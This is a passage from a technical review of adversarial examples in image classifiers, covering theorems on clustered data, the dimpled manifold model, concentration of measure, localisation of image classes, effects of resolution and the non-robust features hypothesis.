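All three theorems concern two-layer ReLU networks with two classes, and their assumptions are hard to meet at realistic sizes. With ten clusters, $k^{10}$ is ten billion, although Li and colleagues say their conditions may not be the tightest. For 3,072 inputs, Frei and colleagues' condition allows at most nine clusters, even if the cluster centres are exactly orthogonal and a typical point is only one unit from its centre. The theorems show that training can be biased towards a fragile solution, but not how much of a real network's weakness comes from this bias.

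Li and colleagues merged the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups of five, then trained one network on the two group labels and another on the original ten. They used both networks to decide which group a photograph belonged to, and the one trained on ten labels was more robust. Training on finer labels also improved robustness when the task was to tell odd MNIST digits from even ones. Their explanation is that finer labels force the network to keep the clusters apart instead of averaging them. They prove that, on their clustered data, this restores robustness up to a constant factor. The benefit is limited on photographs, since ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers already learn from ten labels and are still easy to fool.

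Changing the neurons can have a similar effect. Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, took nearly the same clustered data and raised the ReLU's output to a power $p$, divided by the length of the neuron's weights to the power $p-1$. For an input of length 1, the neuron's output becomes

$$\sigma(w \cdot x)\,\cos^{p-1}(x, w)$$

where the cosine is that of the angle between the input and the weights. With $p = 1$, this is an ordinary ReLU. Early in training, every cluster that activates a neuron pulls on it with equal force, so the neuron drifts towards their average. With $p = 3$, the clusters closest to the neuron's current direction pull hardest, so the neuron tends to settle on one of them.

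Min and Vidal proved parts of this account and tested the rest. In a simulation with ten clusters, the ordinary network learned the two class averages, while the modified one learned all ten cluster centres and was much more robust. The modified network was also more robust at telling odd digits from even ones in MNIST, although its neurons didn't learn the individual digits. The tendency to find fragile solutions therefore depends on the architecture and the labels as well as on gradient descent.

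### The dimpled manifold model

In *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021) propose a more general explanation of how the boundary ends up so close to the data. They start from the data manifold, the lower-dimensional set that natural images lie on or near.

Natural images can be pictured as points on a flat horizontal sheet inside a three-dimensional cube, with clusters of red and blue examples arranged like a chessboard. In an experiment, a network trained on data like this learned a boundary that lay almost flat along the sheet, rather than the vertical walls between clusters that we might expect. The boundary dipped slightly below each red cluster and rose slightly above each blue one.

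They propose that training gets there in two phases:

1. In a short clinging phase, the boundary moves from its random starting position to lie very close to the whole manifold.
2. In a longer dimpling phase, it develops shallow bumps that put each training example on the correct side.

Shamir and colleagues compare the boundary to a thin sheet of metal under a hammer. If it starts well above the images, training pushes it down at examples of the class that is on the wrong side and leaves it alone at the other class. If it starts below them, training pushes it up. Nearly all of this movement is towards the manifold, so the boundary follows the manifold's shape. They also propose that networks develop steep slopes perpendicular to the manifold, because steep slopes let shallow dimples separate neighbouring examples with high confidence.

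The model explains several odd facts. Adversarial examples are close to the original images because the dimples are shallow, so an attacker can cross the boundary by moving a short distance perpendicular to the manifold instead of along it to another class. The perturbations look like noise because moving perpendicular to the manifold typically changes every pixel by a tiny amount. Making a network more robust lowers its accuracy because a network with gentler slopes needs deeper dimples with sharper bends, which are harder to learn.

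In two small simulations, with data on a line in the plane and on a plane in three dimensions, the boundary visibly moved close to the data first and formed dimples later. Nobody can draw the boundary for photographs, so Shamir and colleagues tracked the average distance from CIFAR-10 test images to the boundary of a ResNet50, a common deep network. The distance fell quickly in the first few epochs, or passes through the training data, and then fluctuated without falling further. This fits the model, but the distance was already small before training began. The average distance also doesn't show the direction in which the boundary approached, so a tilting boundary could produce the same pattern.

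They also split adversarial perturbations into two parts. They used an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and then reconstructs them, to approximate the manifold and its local directions around each test image. In the examples they show, the part of the perturbation perpendicular to the manifold was almost enough to change the answer by itself. The part along the manifold barely affected the scores, but looked meaningful. In one digit, it began to open the two loops of an 8 to make a 2. In a photograph of an aeroplane that the attack was turning into a ship, it turned the grass blue. Attacks restricted to the manifold from the start needed much larger changes than attacks restricted to the perpendicular directions.

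This evidence is weaker than it looks, because almost any direction in a high-dimensional space is nearly perpendicular to a manifold with far fewer dimensions. According to Shamir and colleagues, the manifold typically has ten to a hundred times fewer dimensions than the input space. A random direction would have only about 10% to 32% of its length along such a manifold. If a network's slopes pointed in random directions, the part of a perturbation along the manifold would therefore be short, and an attack restricted to the manifold would need changes about three to ten times as large. The measured effects support the model only if they are stronger than this.

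Random slopes, however, would not turn the grass blue under a plane that is being changed into a ship. The resemblance to the target class suggests that the network has learned something sensible along the manifold. Leftover starting weights would lead to the same pattern, with learned slopes in the directions of the data and random ones everywhere else. The dimpled manifold model proposes that training builds up steep slopes perpendicular to the manifold. That can't happen in the network that Melamed and colleagues analysed, because training never changes the weights that produce those slopes. A network that trains all of its layers could still build them up by increasing the later weights.

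The model also does not explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks. Shamir and colleagues list this as the main open problem, and hope to explain it by the shape of the manifold, which is the same for every network.

### Are adversarial examples on or off the data manifold?

Shamir and colleagues describe two earlier papers that also place adversarial examples off the manifold. By their account, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018) used geometric arguments to show this, and found that the number of dimensions perpendicular to the manifold matters a great deal. Shamir and colleagues also report that Stutz and colleagues (2019) found adversarial examples off the manifold, and claimed that any on it are simply generalisation errors, meaning ordinary mistakes on inputs that could have turned up in a test set.

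This is hard to test with photographs because another network has to approximate the manifold. Kindermans and Staats avoided the problem by using drawings of curves. Bending a curve always gives another valid drawing, while changing the pixels can give an image that isn't one. Bending barely lowered their network's accuracy, but small pixel changes fooled it on most drawings.

This result supports the claim by Stutz and colleagues. An attacker who can only bend curves finds few errors beyond the ordinary ones. The result also suggests that more data of the same kind won't help much, because the network had already trained on 66 million drawings, and training on more valid drawings doesn't teach it how to handle invalid ones. The comparison is inexact because the two attacks measure size differently and a change to the pixels can also partly bend the curve.

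However, the theorems about clustered data show that adversarial examples don't require a thin manifold. Frei and colleagues add random noise in every direction to each cluster, so the data fill all the dimensions and there are no perpendicular directions, but the networks are still fragile. The perturbation that fools them is a combination of the cluster centres, so it lies within the subspace that the centres span, where the network has learned from plenty of examples. But it moves the input away from the clusters, to a place between many of them where there are no data.

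A perturbation that is "off the manifold" may therefore either point in a direction in which the data never vary or combine familiar directions in an unfamiliar way. Smaller starting weights help with unused directions, but in experiments by Melamed and colleagues they had almost no effect on attacks within the data subspace. Projecting each input back onto the subspace would not remove an unfamiliar combination of directions within it either. Veerabadran and colleagues found that people can detect something in adversarial perturbations, which would be surprising if the perturbations consisted only of leftover random weights.

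### Networks that have never been trained

If fitting the data were the only cause of adversarial examples, an untrained network with random weights should not have them. Correctness means little for such a network, so the test is whether a small change to the input can flip its output.

Neural networks with random weights can have adversarial examples. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities on SO(d)* (Daniely, 2025) traces the first proof to Daniely and Shacham (2020), which covered random ReLU networks of fixed depth in which each layer is narrower than the one before. Bubeck and colleagues (2021) removed the narrowing requirement for two-layer networks. Bartlett and colleagues (2021) extended the result to deeper networks and showed that a single gradient step is enough to find the perturbation. Montanari and Wu (2022) dropped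 the remaining conditions on width.

Daniely extends these results to convolutional networks, which apply the same weights at every position in an image. The proof is simplest for a network whose activation function satisfies $\sigma(-x) = -\sigma(x)$, as some sigmoid functions do. In such a network, reversing the sign of an input reverses the sign of the output, so the output is positive for half of the input's rotated versions and negative for the other half. In high dimensions, nearly every rotated version lies close to both halves. The first layer's weights are random with no preferred direction, so the original input can be treated as a randomly chosen rotated version, which very probably lies close to both halves.

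For a network in which the first layer connects every neuron to all $d$ inputs, this gives an adversarial example within a distance of

$$\frac{\tau}{\sqrt{d-2}}\,\|x\|_2 \quad \text{with probability at least} \quad 1 - 2e^{-\tau^2/32}$$

unless the output is exactly zero. To make the probability 90%, $\tau$ has to be about 9.8. The guaranteed distance is then 18% of the input's length for an image the size of a CIFAR-10 photograph, and 2.5% for one the size of an ImageNet photograph. A CIFAR-10 photograph with an average colour value of 0.5 has a length of at least 27.7, so 18% is about 5. Paiton and colleagues fooled a trained network on nearly all of their CIFAR-10 images with changes of 0.25. The formula gives only an upper limit, and random networks may well be more fragile than this. But it doesn't prove that they are as fragile as trained ones.

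In a convolutional network, $d$ is the number of values at each position, not in the whole image. A colour photograph has only three values per pixel, far too few for the guarantee to be useful. The theorem is more informative for inputs with many values at each position. A second theorem covers convolutional ReLU networks of fixed depth, but its constants are unspecified, so it doesn't give a distance for any particular network.

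Vardi and colleagues object that trained networks are not random, so results for random weights may not hold after training. But in the networks that Melamed and colleagues studied, training never changes the part of the weights perpendicular to the data. That part stays random, so some of the original fragility survives. Very small starting weights would remove most of this fragility, but the networks in the theorem by Li and colleagues start with such weights and become fragile as they learn.

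## Are adversarial examples unavoidable in high dimensions?

If training puts the decision boundary in the wrong place, better training should be able to move it, but some researchers think geometry limits how much this can help. In many high-dimensional spaces, almost every point lies close to any set that takes up a substantial part of the space, a property called concentration of measure. If the misclassified inputs take up enough of the space, almost every input must therefore be close to one of them, whatever the classifier.

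### Why errors on a sphere are never far away

On a sphere of radius 1 in $n$ dimensions, the squares of a point's coordinates add up to 1, so they average $1/n$. Each coordinate of a random point is roughly normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{n}$. In 500 dimensions that is about 0.045, so 98% of the sphere lies within about 0.10 of the equator, whichever direction we call north.

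Suppose a classifier is wrong on 1% of the unit sphere, and its errors form a cap around the north pole. In three dimensions, the cap is a small patch whose edge is 1.37 from the equator. In 500 dimensions, there is so little area near the pole that the cap has to stretch almost to the equator to cover 1% of the sphere. Half of the sphere is then within about 0.10 of an error, and 99% is within 0.21.

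Rearranging the errors doesn't help. By a theorem called an isoperimetric inequality, no set of the same area has fewer points within a given distance of it than a cap has. (The proof by Daniely for untrained networks uses an inequality of the same kind.) Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, give a bound for sets that cover at least half of the sphere. The points within a distance $\epsilon$ of such a set make up at least

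$$1 - \sqrt{\frac{\pi}{8}}\; e^{-(n-1)\epsilon^2/2}$$

of the sphere. For $\epsilon = 0.1$ and 500 dimensions, that is about 95%. In three dimensions, the points within 0.1 of a hemisphere make up only 55%.

### Two spheres, one inside the other

*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer et al., 2018) turns this geometry into a classification task. Each input is a point on one of two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, and the classifier has to tell which sphere the point is on. The researchers know every correct answer and can draw as many new test points as they like.

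A ReLU network with two hidden layers, trained on 50 million points, made no errors on 10 million new points from each of two concentric spheres. An attack then used gradient steps that kept each point on its own sphere, so its correct label couldn't change. The attack found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random starting points on the inner sphere. By comparison, the closest pair among 10,000 random points on that sphere was 1.25 apart.

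All of these errors are on the data manifold, so an attacker doesn't always have to leave it. The distance of 0.18 is larger than it sounds, since the other sphere is only 0.3 away. The same kind of network did better in fewer dimensions. With 100 dimensions, the average distance settled at about 0.7, and with 90 or fewer the attack found no errors.

Gilmer and colleagues proved that the error rate limits the average distance to the nearest error. For an error rate $\mu$ on the inner sphere, the largest possible average is approximately

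$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)$ is the number of standard deviations above the mean that leaves a share $\mu$ of a normal distribution beyond it. In 500 dimensions, the formula gives:

| Error rate | Largest average distance to an error |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.10 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.17 |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.23 |
| 1 in $10^{20}$ | 0.41 |

Reducing the error rate from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 million only slightly more than doubles the distance to the nearest error. A network can therefore pass a test with millions of inputs and still have an error close to nearly every one of them.

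Gilmer and colleagues also trained 60 networks, using three architectures and training sets of different sizes. Whenever they could measure a network's error rate, the average distance to the nearest error was close to the largest value the formula allows, so the network was about as robust as it could be at that error rate. An eight-layer network with 29 million parameters followed much the same curve as a far simpler one.

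The theorem doesn't imply that a classifier has to make errors. In this task, a rule that checks whether the input's length is above or below 1.15 is always right. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a method that learns a nearly perfect, robust classifier from a modest number of examples. It links any two points whose distance is below a threshold slightly above 1.41. In high dimensions, nearly all pairs on the inner sphere are about 1.41 apart, while pairs on the outer sphere are further apart, so the inner points form one large group and the outer points stay isolated.

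A simpler network in the experiments by Gilmer and colleagues shows how a classifier can be almost perfect and still have these errors. It squares the activity of each hidden neuron, and its boundary is the surface where

$$\sum_{i=1}^{500} \alpha_i z_i^2 = 1$$

Here $z$ is a rotated version of the input and the $\alpha_i$ depend on the learned weights. The network is always right if every $\alpha_i$ is between $1/1.3^2$, or about 0.59, and 1. After training on 50 million points, all 500 were in this range. After training on only a million, 325 were outside it, yet the network made no errors on 20 million test points. Gilmer and colleagues estimated this network's error rate at about $10^{-20}$, far too low for any test set to reveal. For a random point, the values that are too high and those that are too low nearly cancel out, but an attacker can rotate the point towards a direction where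 the value is wrong.

They also started the same network with all the values in the correct range. Further training lowered its average loss but moved many of the values out of that range, and after 1,000 steps the attack could find errors again. Training can therefore move a network away from a perfect solution even on a task where one is possible.

The limit is much looser for real images. Gilmer and colleagues constructed a set that contains about 1% of MNIST digits but is 6.59 away from a digit on average. An ordinary convolutional network had an error rate of 0.7%, and its errors were 1.3 away on average. The geometry of MNIST would allow a classifier with about the same error rate to have errors five times as far away. The limit is looser because digits vary a great deal in a few directions and little in most others, whereas a sphere is the same in every direction.

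### From errors in noise to adversarial examples

Sutton and colleagues found that random noise rarely fools a classifier unless it is many times larger than an adversarial perturbation. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, use the errors that large noise does cause to predict how close the adversarial ones are. Suppose we add normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every value of an image, and the classifier gets a share $\mu$ of the noisy copies wrong. If the boundary is flat, the original image's distance to the nearest error is exactly

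$$d = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)$$

With $\sigma = 0.1$ and an error rate of 1%, the distance to the nearest error is 0.23 in any number of dimensions. But the typical length of the noise is $\sigma\sqrt{n}$, which grows with the number of dimensions $n$. It is 0.17 in three dimensions and 5.54 for a CIFAR-10 photograph, more than 20 times the distance to the nearest error.

Ford and colleagues tested this on networks for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For each image, they found the noise level at which the network misclassified 1% of noisy copies, then used a gradient attack to look for the nearest error. Most of the distances were close to those predicted for a flat boundary. In one example, noise with a standard deviation of 0.08 made a network label a photograph of a panda "miniature poodle" 0.1% of the time. A flat boundary would put the nearest "poodle" error at a distance of 0.246, and an attack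 found one at 0.189. The noisy copies were typically 31.4 away from the original photograph.

If the flat-boundary formula held for every image, a robust classifier would need a very low error rate in noise. RobustBench's L2 budget for CIFAR-10 is 0.5. To move the nearest error from a distance of 0.23 to 0.5, a classifier would have to reduce its error rate in noise of $\sigma = 0.1$ from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 3.5 million.

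A theorem about noisy images holds for any classifier, even if its boundary isn't flat. At least half of the noisy copies of an image lie within $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)$ of an error, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise and $\mu$ is the error rate on those copies. A flat boundary achieves exactly this distance, and no boundary with the same error rate can achieve a larger one. The five networks that Ford and colleagues tested came close to this limit. However, the theorem applies to copies that already contain a lot of noise. Attackers usually start from a clean image, for which the formula is only a good approximation.

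An adversarially trained MNIST network was an exception. It withstood larger adversarial perturbations than an ordinary network but handled noise no better, so robustness near the clean images doesn't always require fewer errors in noise. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training improved robustness to both adversarial perturbations and noise.

This work makes the closeness of adversarial examples less surprising, but it doesn't explain why noise causes errors. Training on noisy images helps only partly. Ford and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network with noise of $\sigma = 0.15$, and it classified 99.9% of noisy training images correctly but only 77.5% of noisy test images. Still, researchers can use the link between adversarial examples and errors in noise to quickly check new defences. Several published ImageNet defences that were later found not to work had also failed to reduce errors in noise.

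### Theorems that apply to every classifier

The argument about caps works in many other spaces. *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) proves a general version using the error-region definition. The proof assumes only that the inputs come from a concentrated space, in which most points lie close to any set that contains at least half of the probability.

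The proof applies concentration twice. If the classifier is wrong on, say, 1% of inputs, the first application implies that at least half of all inputs are close to an error. Applying concentration again to that half shows that nearly all inputs are close to an error.

Random strings of bits are one such space, with distance measured by the number of bits an attacker changes. Suppose a classifier is wrong on the 1% of 10,000-bit strings that contain the most 1s, which are those with at least about 5,116. A typical string has about 5,000, so an attacker needs to change only about 116 bits, or 1.2% of the string. For a million-bit string, the same calculation gives about 1,160 bits, or 0.12%. The number of changes needed grows with the square root of the string's length, so it is a smaller share of a longer string.

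Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, start from a different assumption. They suppose that a generator produces every natural image from a list of $d$ random numbers, each drawn from a standard normal distribution. The generator has to be smooth, so that a small change to the numbers makes only a small change to the image. If moving the list by one unit changes the image by at most $L$, and no label covers more than half of the images, then the share of images whose label changes within a distance $\eta$ is at least

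$$1 - \sqrt{\frac{\pi}{2}}\; e^{-\eta^2/(2L^2)}$$

For $\eta = 2L$, this share is 83%. If the images are scaled to be about as long as the lists, a typical image has length about $\sqrt{d}$. With $L = 1$, a change of 2 is 20% of the image's length if $d$ is 100, but 2% if $d$ is 10,000. The dimension that matters is the number of ways natural images vary, not the number of pixels.

The generator could also have produced the altered image, so the adversarial examples in this theorem also lie on the data manifold. Fawzi and colleagues prove that two classifiers that rarely disagree on natural images share many of these perturbations, which may help explain why adversarial examples transfer.

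Fawzi and colleagues use the prediction-change definition, which doesn't depend on whether the classifier's answers are correct, so their theorem applies to people as well. They conclude that if people are robust to small changes, a smooth generator with many independent inputs can't be an accurate model of natural images.

Shafahi and colleagues avoid the generator and work directly with images whose values lie between 0 and 1, which are points in an $n$-dimensional cube. Let $U$ be the highest probability density that class $i$ reaches anywhere in the cube. If the classifier gives label $i$ to no more than half of the cube, a random input from class $i$ is either misclassified already or has an adversarial example within an L2 distance $\epsilon$, with probability at least

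$$1 - U\,\frac{e^{-\pi\epsilon^2}}{2\pi\epsilon}$$

(The paper prints $2\pi$ in the exponent, but Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues point out that its proof gives $\pi$.) The other labels cover at least half of the cube, so all but a tiny volume lies within $\epsilon$ of them. Inputs that are safe from attack lie in this remaining volume, where the class's density is at most $U$, so the probability of drawing a safe input is at most $U$ times the volume.

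Suppose ten classes divide the cube equally and each is spread evenly over its own tenth, so that $U = 10$. At $\epsilon = 1$, the guarantee is 93%. The number of dimensions doesn't appear in the formula, but it affects how visible the change is. A change of length 1, spread evenly over the image, alters each value by 0.018 in a CIFAR-10 photograph but by only 0.0026 in an ImageNet photograph at a common size of 150,528 values.

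This result depends partly on the L2 norm, because a change of length 1 is also enough to turn a single value from black to white. With two classes spread evenly over the cube, a classifier that checks whether one particular value is above 0.5 is nearly as robust as the theorem permits, and an attacker can always defeat it by changing that value. But under an L-infinity limit of 8/255, the attacker succeeds only if the value is already close to 0.5. Shafahi and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee for the cube is much weaker in the L-infinity norm, and that this is due to the geometry of the cube rather than a flaw in the proof.

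They use the corrupted-instance definition. The four theorems compare as follows:

| Theorem | What it assumes about the inputs | Definition | Covers perfect classifiers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gilmer and colleagues | Spread evenly over a sphere | Error region | No |
| Mahloujifar and colleagues | Any concentrated space | Error region | No |
| Fawzi and colleagues | A smooth generator with many independent inputs | Prediction change | Yes |
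| Shafahi and colleagues | Each class has a limited density on the sphere or cube | Corrupted instance | Yes |

A perfect classifier changes its answer only when the correct answer changes, so for such a classifier the last two theorems mean that most inputs lie close to the true boundary between classes. If the theorems applied to photographs, a small change could turn most pictures of cats into something people would no longer call a cat. That seems to be false for changes as small as those that fool networks, so at least one of the theorems' assumptions probably doesn't hold for photographs.

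### How much room do images take up?

The theorem for the cube gives only a weak guarantee when $U$ is large. Suppose a class is spread evenly over a region that covers half of the range in each of 3,072 coordinates. The region's volume is $2^{-3072}$, so $U$ is $2^{3072}$. To guarantee an adversarial example for even half of the inputs, $\epsilon$ then has to be about 26, an average change of 0.47 per value, which is almost enough to turn a black picture mid-grey.

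Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, show that robust classification depends on classes being confined in this way. They say that a class is concentrated if some set $S$ contains nearly all of its inputs and has a volume of at most

$$\mathrm{Vol}(S) \leq C e^{-n\epsilon}$$

for some constant $C$. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues call such a class "localised" instead, which avoids confusion with concentration of measure.

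Pal and colleagues prove that if a classifier is robust to L2 changes of size $\epsilon$, at least one class must be localised, meaning concentrated in a small volume of the input space. An input is safe only if it is at least $\epsilon$ from the boundary of its decision region, and in high dimensions the part of a region that far inside has almost none of the region's volume. Reducing the radius of a three-dimensional ball by 1% removes about 3% of its volume. In 3,072 dimensions, the same reduction leaves about $4 \times 10^{-14}$ of the volume.

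Localisation alone isn't enough, since two classes could occupy the same small region. Pal and colleagues therefore add a second condition, that few inputs of any class lie within $2\epsilon$ of the regions that hold the other classes. When both conditions hold, a robust classifier exists, by essentially the same argument that Yang and colleagues used for separated classes.

In one of their examples, inputs of the first class lie within 0.1 of a point $P$ on a sphere, with a density that rises without limit towards $P$. The second class is spread evenly over the rest of the sphere. $U$ is infinite for the first class, so the sphere version of the Shafahi theorem guarantees nothing. A flat boundary 0.1 from $P$ separates the classes perfectly. An attacker who can move an input by 0.01 changes the answer for only a tenth of the first class and, in high dimensions, for almost none of the second.

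Pal and colleagues argue that people's robustness suggests that natural images are localised. Their theorem shows that a robust classifier can exist but doesn't generally give a way to find one. It doesn't contradict the earlier theorems, which assume more spread-out inputs, so the disagreement is about what real images are like. *It Is All About Data* (2023), a survey, describes other papers that try to settle this by measuring how concentrated a dataset is and estimating the limit this places on robustness.

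### What happens when images get larger

Shafahi and colleagues studied how a dataset's limit depends on resolution. Like Tanay and Griffin, they enlarged MNIST digits by replacing each pixel with a $b \times b$ block of identical pixels. This multiplies the L2 length of any change by $b$, and they proved that it also multiplies the smallest change that can defeat every possible classifier by exactly $b$. The limit on the change per pixel therefore stays the same.

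Ordinary networks nevertheless became easier to fool on the larger digits, while adversarially trained networks did not. Each time the width of the digits doubled, the adversarially trained networks withstood L2 changes about twice as large. The ordinary networks' extra weakness therefore came from training, not the number of dimensions. Shafahi and colleagues also found that CIFAR-10 photographs were far easier to attack than digits enlarged to 56 by 56 pixels, although the two have nearly the same number of values. They attribute the difference to the greater variety of the photographs.

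But enlarged digits contain no new detail. In June 2026, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested the effect of resolution by shrinking large real images. They used three datasets: VegSeed, with 15 kinds of vegetable seeds; Food-30, with 30 kinds of food; and ResynthDB, where the task is to tell which of ten AI image generators made a picture.

They first estimated how localised the classes were. For each class, they found the perpendicular directions along which its images vary, called principal components, and drew a box along those directions just large enough to hold all of the images. If the box has volume $V$, the localisation rate is

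$$\lambda = -\frac{\ln V}{n}$$

The average rate rose with resolution in every dataset:

| Dataset | 32 × 32 pixels | 48 × 48 | 64 × 64 | 96 × 96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 0.80 | 1.34 | 1.82 | 2.91 |
| Food-30 | 0.82 | 1.17 | 1.53 | 2.27 |
| ResynthDB | 1.28 | 1.66 | 2.02 | 2.70 |

A rate of 0.80 means that the sides of the box have an average length (the geometric mean) of 0.45. At 2.91, it is 0.054. A class inside a box of volume $e^{-\lambda n}$ must reach a density of at least $e^{\lambda n}$ somewhere. If $\gamma$ is the mean squared change per value, the guarantee from Shafahi and colleagues becomes at best

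$$1 - \frac{e^{-n(\pi\gamma - \lambda)}}{2\pi\sqrt{n\gamma}}$$

In dimensions this high, the guarantee is positive only if $\gamma$ is at least about $\lambda/\pi$. For VegSeed, this means an average change per value of about 0.5 at 32 pixels and about 0.96 at 96 pixels, which is nearly the full range from black to white. Real attacks needed average changes of roughly 0.001 to 0.01. For changes that small, the formula gives a hugely negative number, so it guarantees nothing.

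The exact rates are uncertain. A box in 27,648 dimensions needs more than 27,648 images to have any volume, and each class had at most a few thousand. The researchers therefore made at least 30,000 images per class by flipping, rotating, cropping and filtering the originals. These copies may vary much less than new photographs would, but the rates would have to be wrong by a factor of thousands for the guarantee to hold. Even so, the measurements don't show that a robust classifier exists, because nobody knows how to check whether whole classes of natural images are far enough apart.

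They then attacked 192 networks. They trained four architectures on every dataset at each of four resolutions, from 64 by 64 to 400 by 400 pixels, once with no defence and once each with adversarial training, JPEG compression and a denoising step. For each network, they recorded the smallest mean squared change that fooled it on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. Between the lowest and highest resolutions, this figure for the most robust network fell by a factor of about 6 on Food-30, about 15 on VegSeed and over 20 on ResynthDB.

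Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples become easier to construct as the number of dimensions grows. This is true of the change per value, but not of the total change. A 400-pixel image has 39 times as many values as a 64-pixel one, and the L2 length is the square root of the mean squared change times the number of values. For the most robust networks, their figures imply:

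| Dataset | Average change per value, 64 pixels | Average change per value, 400 pixels | L2 length, 64 pixels | L2 length, 400 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 0.026 | 0.0066 | 2.9 | 4.6 |
| Food-30 | 0.018 | 0.0075 | 2.0 | 5.2 |
| ResynthDB | 0.0084 | 0.0018 | 0.9 | 1.2 |

The total change went up in all three datasets, though it fell for some individual networks, such as an undefended ResNet-50 on ResynthDB (from 0.29 to 0.16). A constant L2 budget would therefore make most of these 400-pixel networks look more robust than the 64-pixel ones, while a constant budget per value makes them look less robust. The change per value is probably the better guide to whether people would notice.

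If a classifier kept computing the same function on the enlarged digits, the change per value would stay constant and the L2 length would grow 6.25-fold, the ratio of 400 to 64. The actual lengths grew only 1.3- to 2.7-fold, so the change in size alone doesn't explain the 400-pixel networks' loss of robustness.

High-dimensional geometry doesn't force this loss. We can shrink any 400-pixel image to 64 pixels by averaging neighbouring pixels and give the result to the 64-pixel network. Averaging can't increase the average change per value, so the combined classifier should be about as robust as the smaller network. On VegSeed, it should withstand changes about four times as large as those the best 400-pixel network withstands. However, it would probably make more mistakes on unaltered images, as the networks for smaller images typically did.

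One of the four architectures helps narrow down the cause. It resizes every image to 224 by 224 pixels before passing it to CLIP, a pretrained image network that the researchers left unchanged, so the number of values entering the network is always the same. Without any defence, the mean squared change needed on Food-30 still fell more than sixfold between 64 and 400 pixels, so a larger network input can't be the reason. Three other things did change with resolution. The researchers trained a new final classifier each time, the larger images contain more real detail, and an attacker can add finer patterns to them. A pattern drawn on a 64-pixel image becomes smooth when the image is enlarged.

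Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the trend comes from geometry, the structure of real images or the networks themselves. The effect was largest on ResynthDB. They suggest it may be stronger when a task depends on weak cues, and telling image generators apart probably does.

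## Do models rely on real patterns that people do not see?

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that ordinary photographs also contain faint patterns that predict the correct label. They argue that networks learn these patterns because doing so improves accuracy, and that attackers fool networks by changing the patterns to indicate the wrong label. If so, a network that mislabels a perturbed photograph is using evidence that is reliable on ordinary images but easy for an attacker to fake.

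The usual training loss does not favor the patterns that people use. If an invisible texture predicts the label "cat" as well as a cat's ears do, using the texture lowers the loss just as much.

### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Suppose there are two classes, with labels $y = 1$ and $y = -1$. Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an input into a number, scaled so that it has mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. Its usefulness, and its usefulness under attack, are

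$$\mathbb{E}\left[y f(x)\right] \qquad \text{and} \qquad \mathbb{E}\left[\min_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} y f(x+\delta)\right]$$

A feature is useful if the first number is positive, and robust if the second is positive too. A useful feature is non-robust if an attacker can make the second number negative, so that the feature points to the wrong label on average.

For example, suppose each input is two numbers. The first, $x_1$, is 1 or −1, and its sign matches the label 90% of the time. The second, $x_2$, is 0.05 or −0.05, and its sign matches the label 95% of the time. An attacker may change each number by up to 0.1.

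| Feature | Usefulness | Usefulness under attack | Accuracy of its sign | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $f_1 = x_1$ | 0.8 | 0.7 | 90% | 90% |
| $f_2 = 20x_2$ | 0.9 | −1.1 | 95% | 0% |

The attacker can lower $f_1$ by only 0.1 but can lower $f_2$ by 2, which is enough to reverse $f_2$ every time. If the two features' errors are independent, the most accurate classifier follows $x_2$ whenever the features disagree. It then classifies about 95% of ordinary inputs correctly, but no attacked ones.

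Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, gives a general formula for linear features. If $f(x)$ is $a \cdot x$ divided by its standard deviation, and the attacker has an L-infinity budget of $\epsilon$, the usefulness under attack is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[y f(x)\right] - \epsilon\,\frac{\sum_i |a_i|}{\mathrm{sd}(a \cdot x)}$$

A linear feature is non-robust if it varies little in the data relative to the size of its weights. Goh looked for such features in CIFAR-10 photographs of trucks and frogs, using the directions along which the photographs vary. No single direction was both useful and non-robust, but adding up many weak, non-robust directions produced a feature that was both.

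Ilyas and colleagues also analyse two normally distributed classes with the same spread and opposite means. If the coordinates vary independently, the most accurate classifier gives coordinate $i$ a weight of $\mu_i/\sigma_i^2$, where $\mu_i$ is its mean in the first class and $\sigma_i$ is its standard deviation. A coordinate with means of ±1 and a standard deviation of 1 gets a weight of 1, while one with means of ±0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.025 gets a weight of 80.

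In their analysis, robust training behaves as if each variance $\sigma^2$ were larger:

$$\sigma_r^2 = \frac{\sigma^2}{2} + \frac{1}{\lambda} + \sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{\lambda} + \frac{\sigma^4}{4}}$$

Here $\lambda$ falls as the attacker's budget grows. At $\lambda = 10$, the two weights become 0.84 and 0.46, so the classifier mostly stops relying on the faint coordinate.

This resembles the tilted boundary of Tanay and Griffin, which also depends heavily on directions where the data barely vary. They attribute the tilt to overfitting, but here it makes the classifier more accurate on new data, so regularisation that only prevented overfitting would not remove it.

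### Taking non-robust features out of the data

In their first experiment, Ilyas and colleagues changed the training images and left the training method alone:

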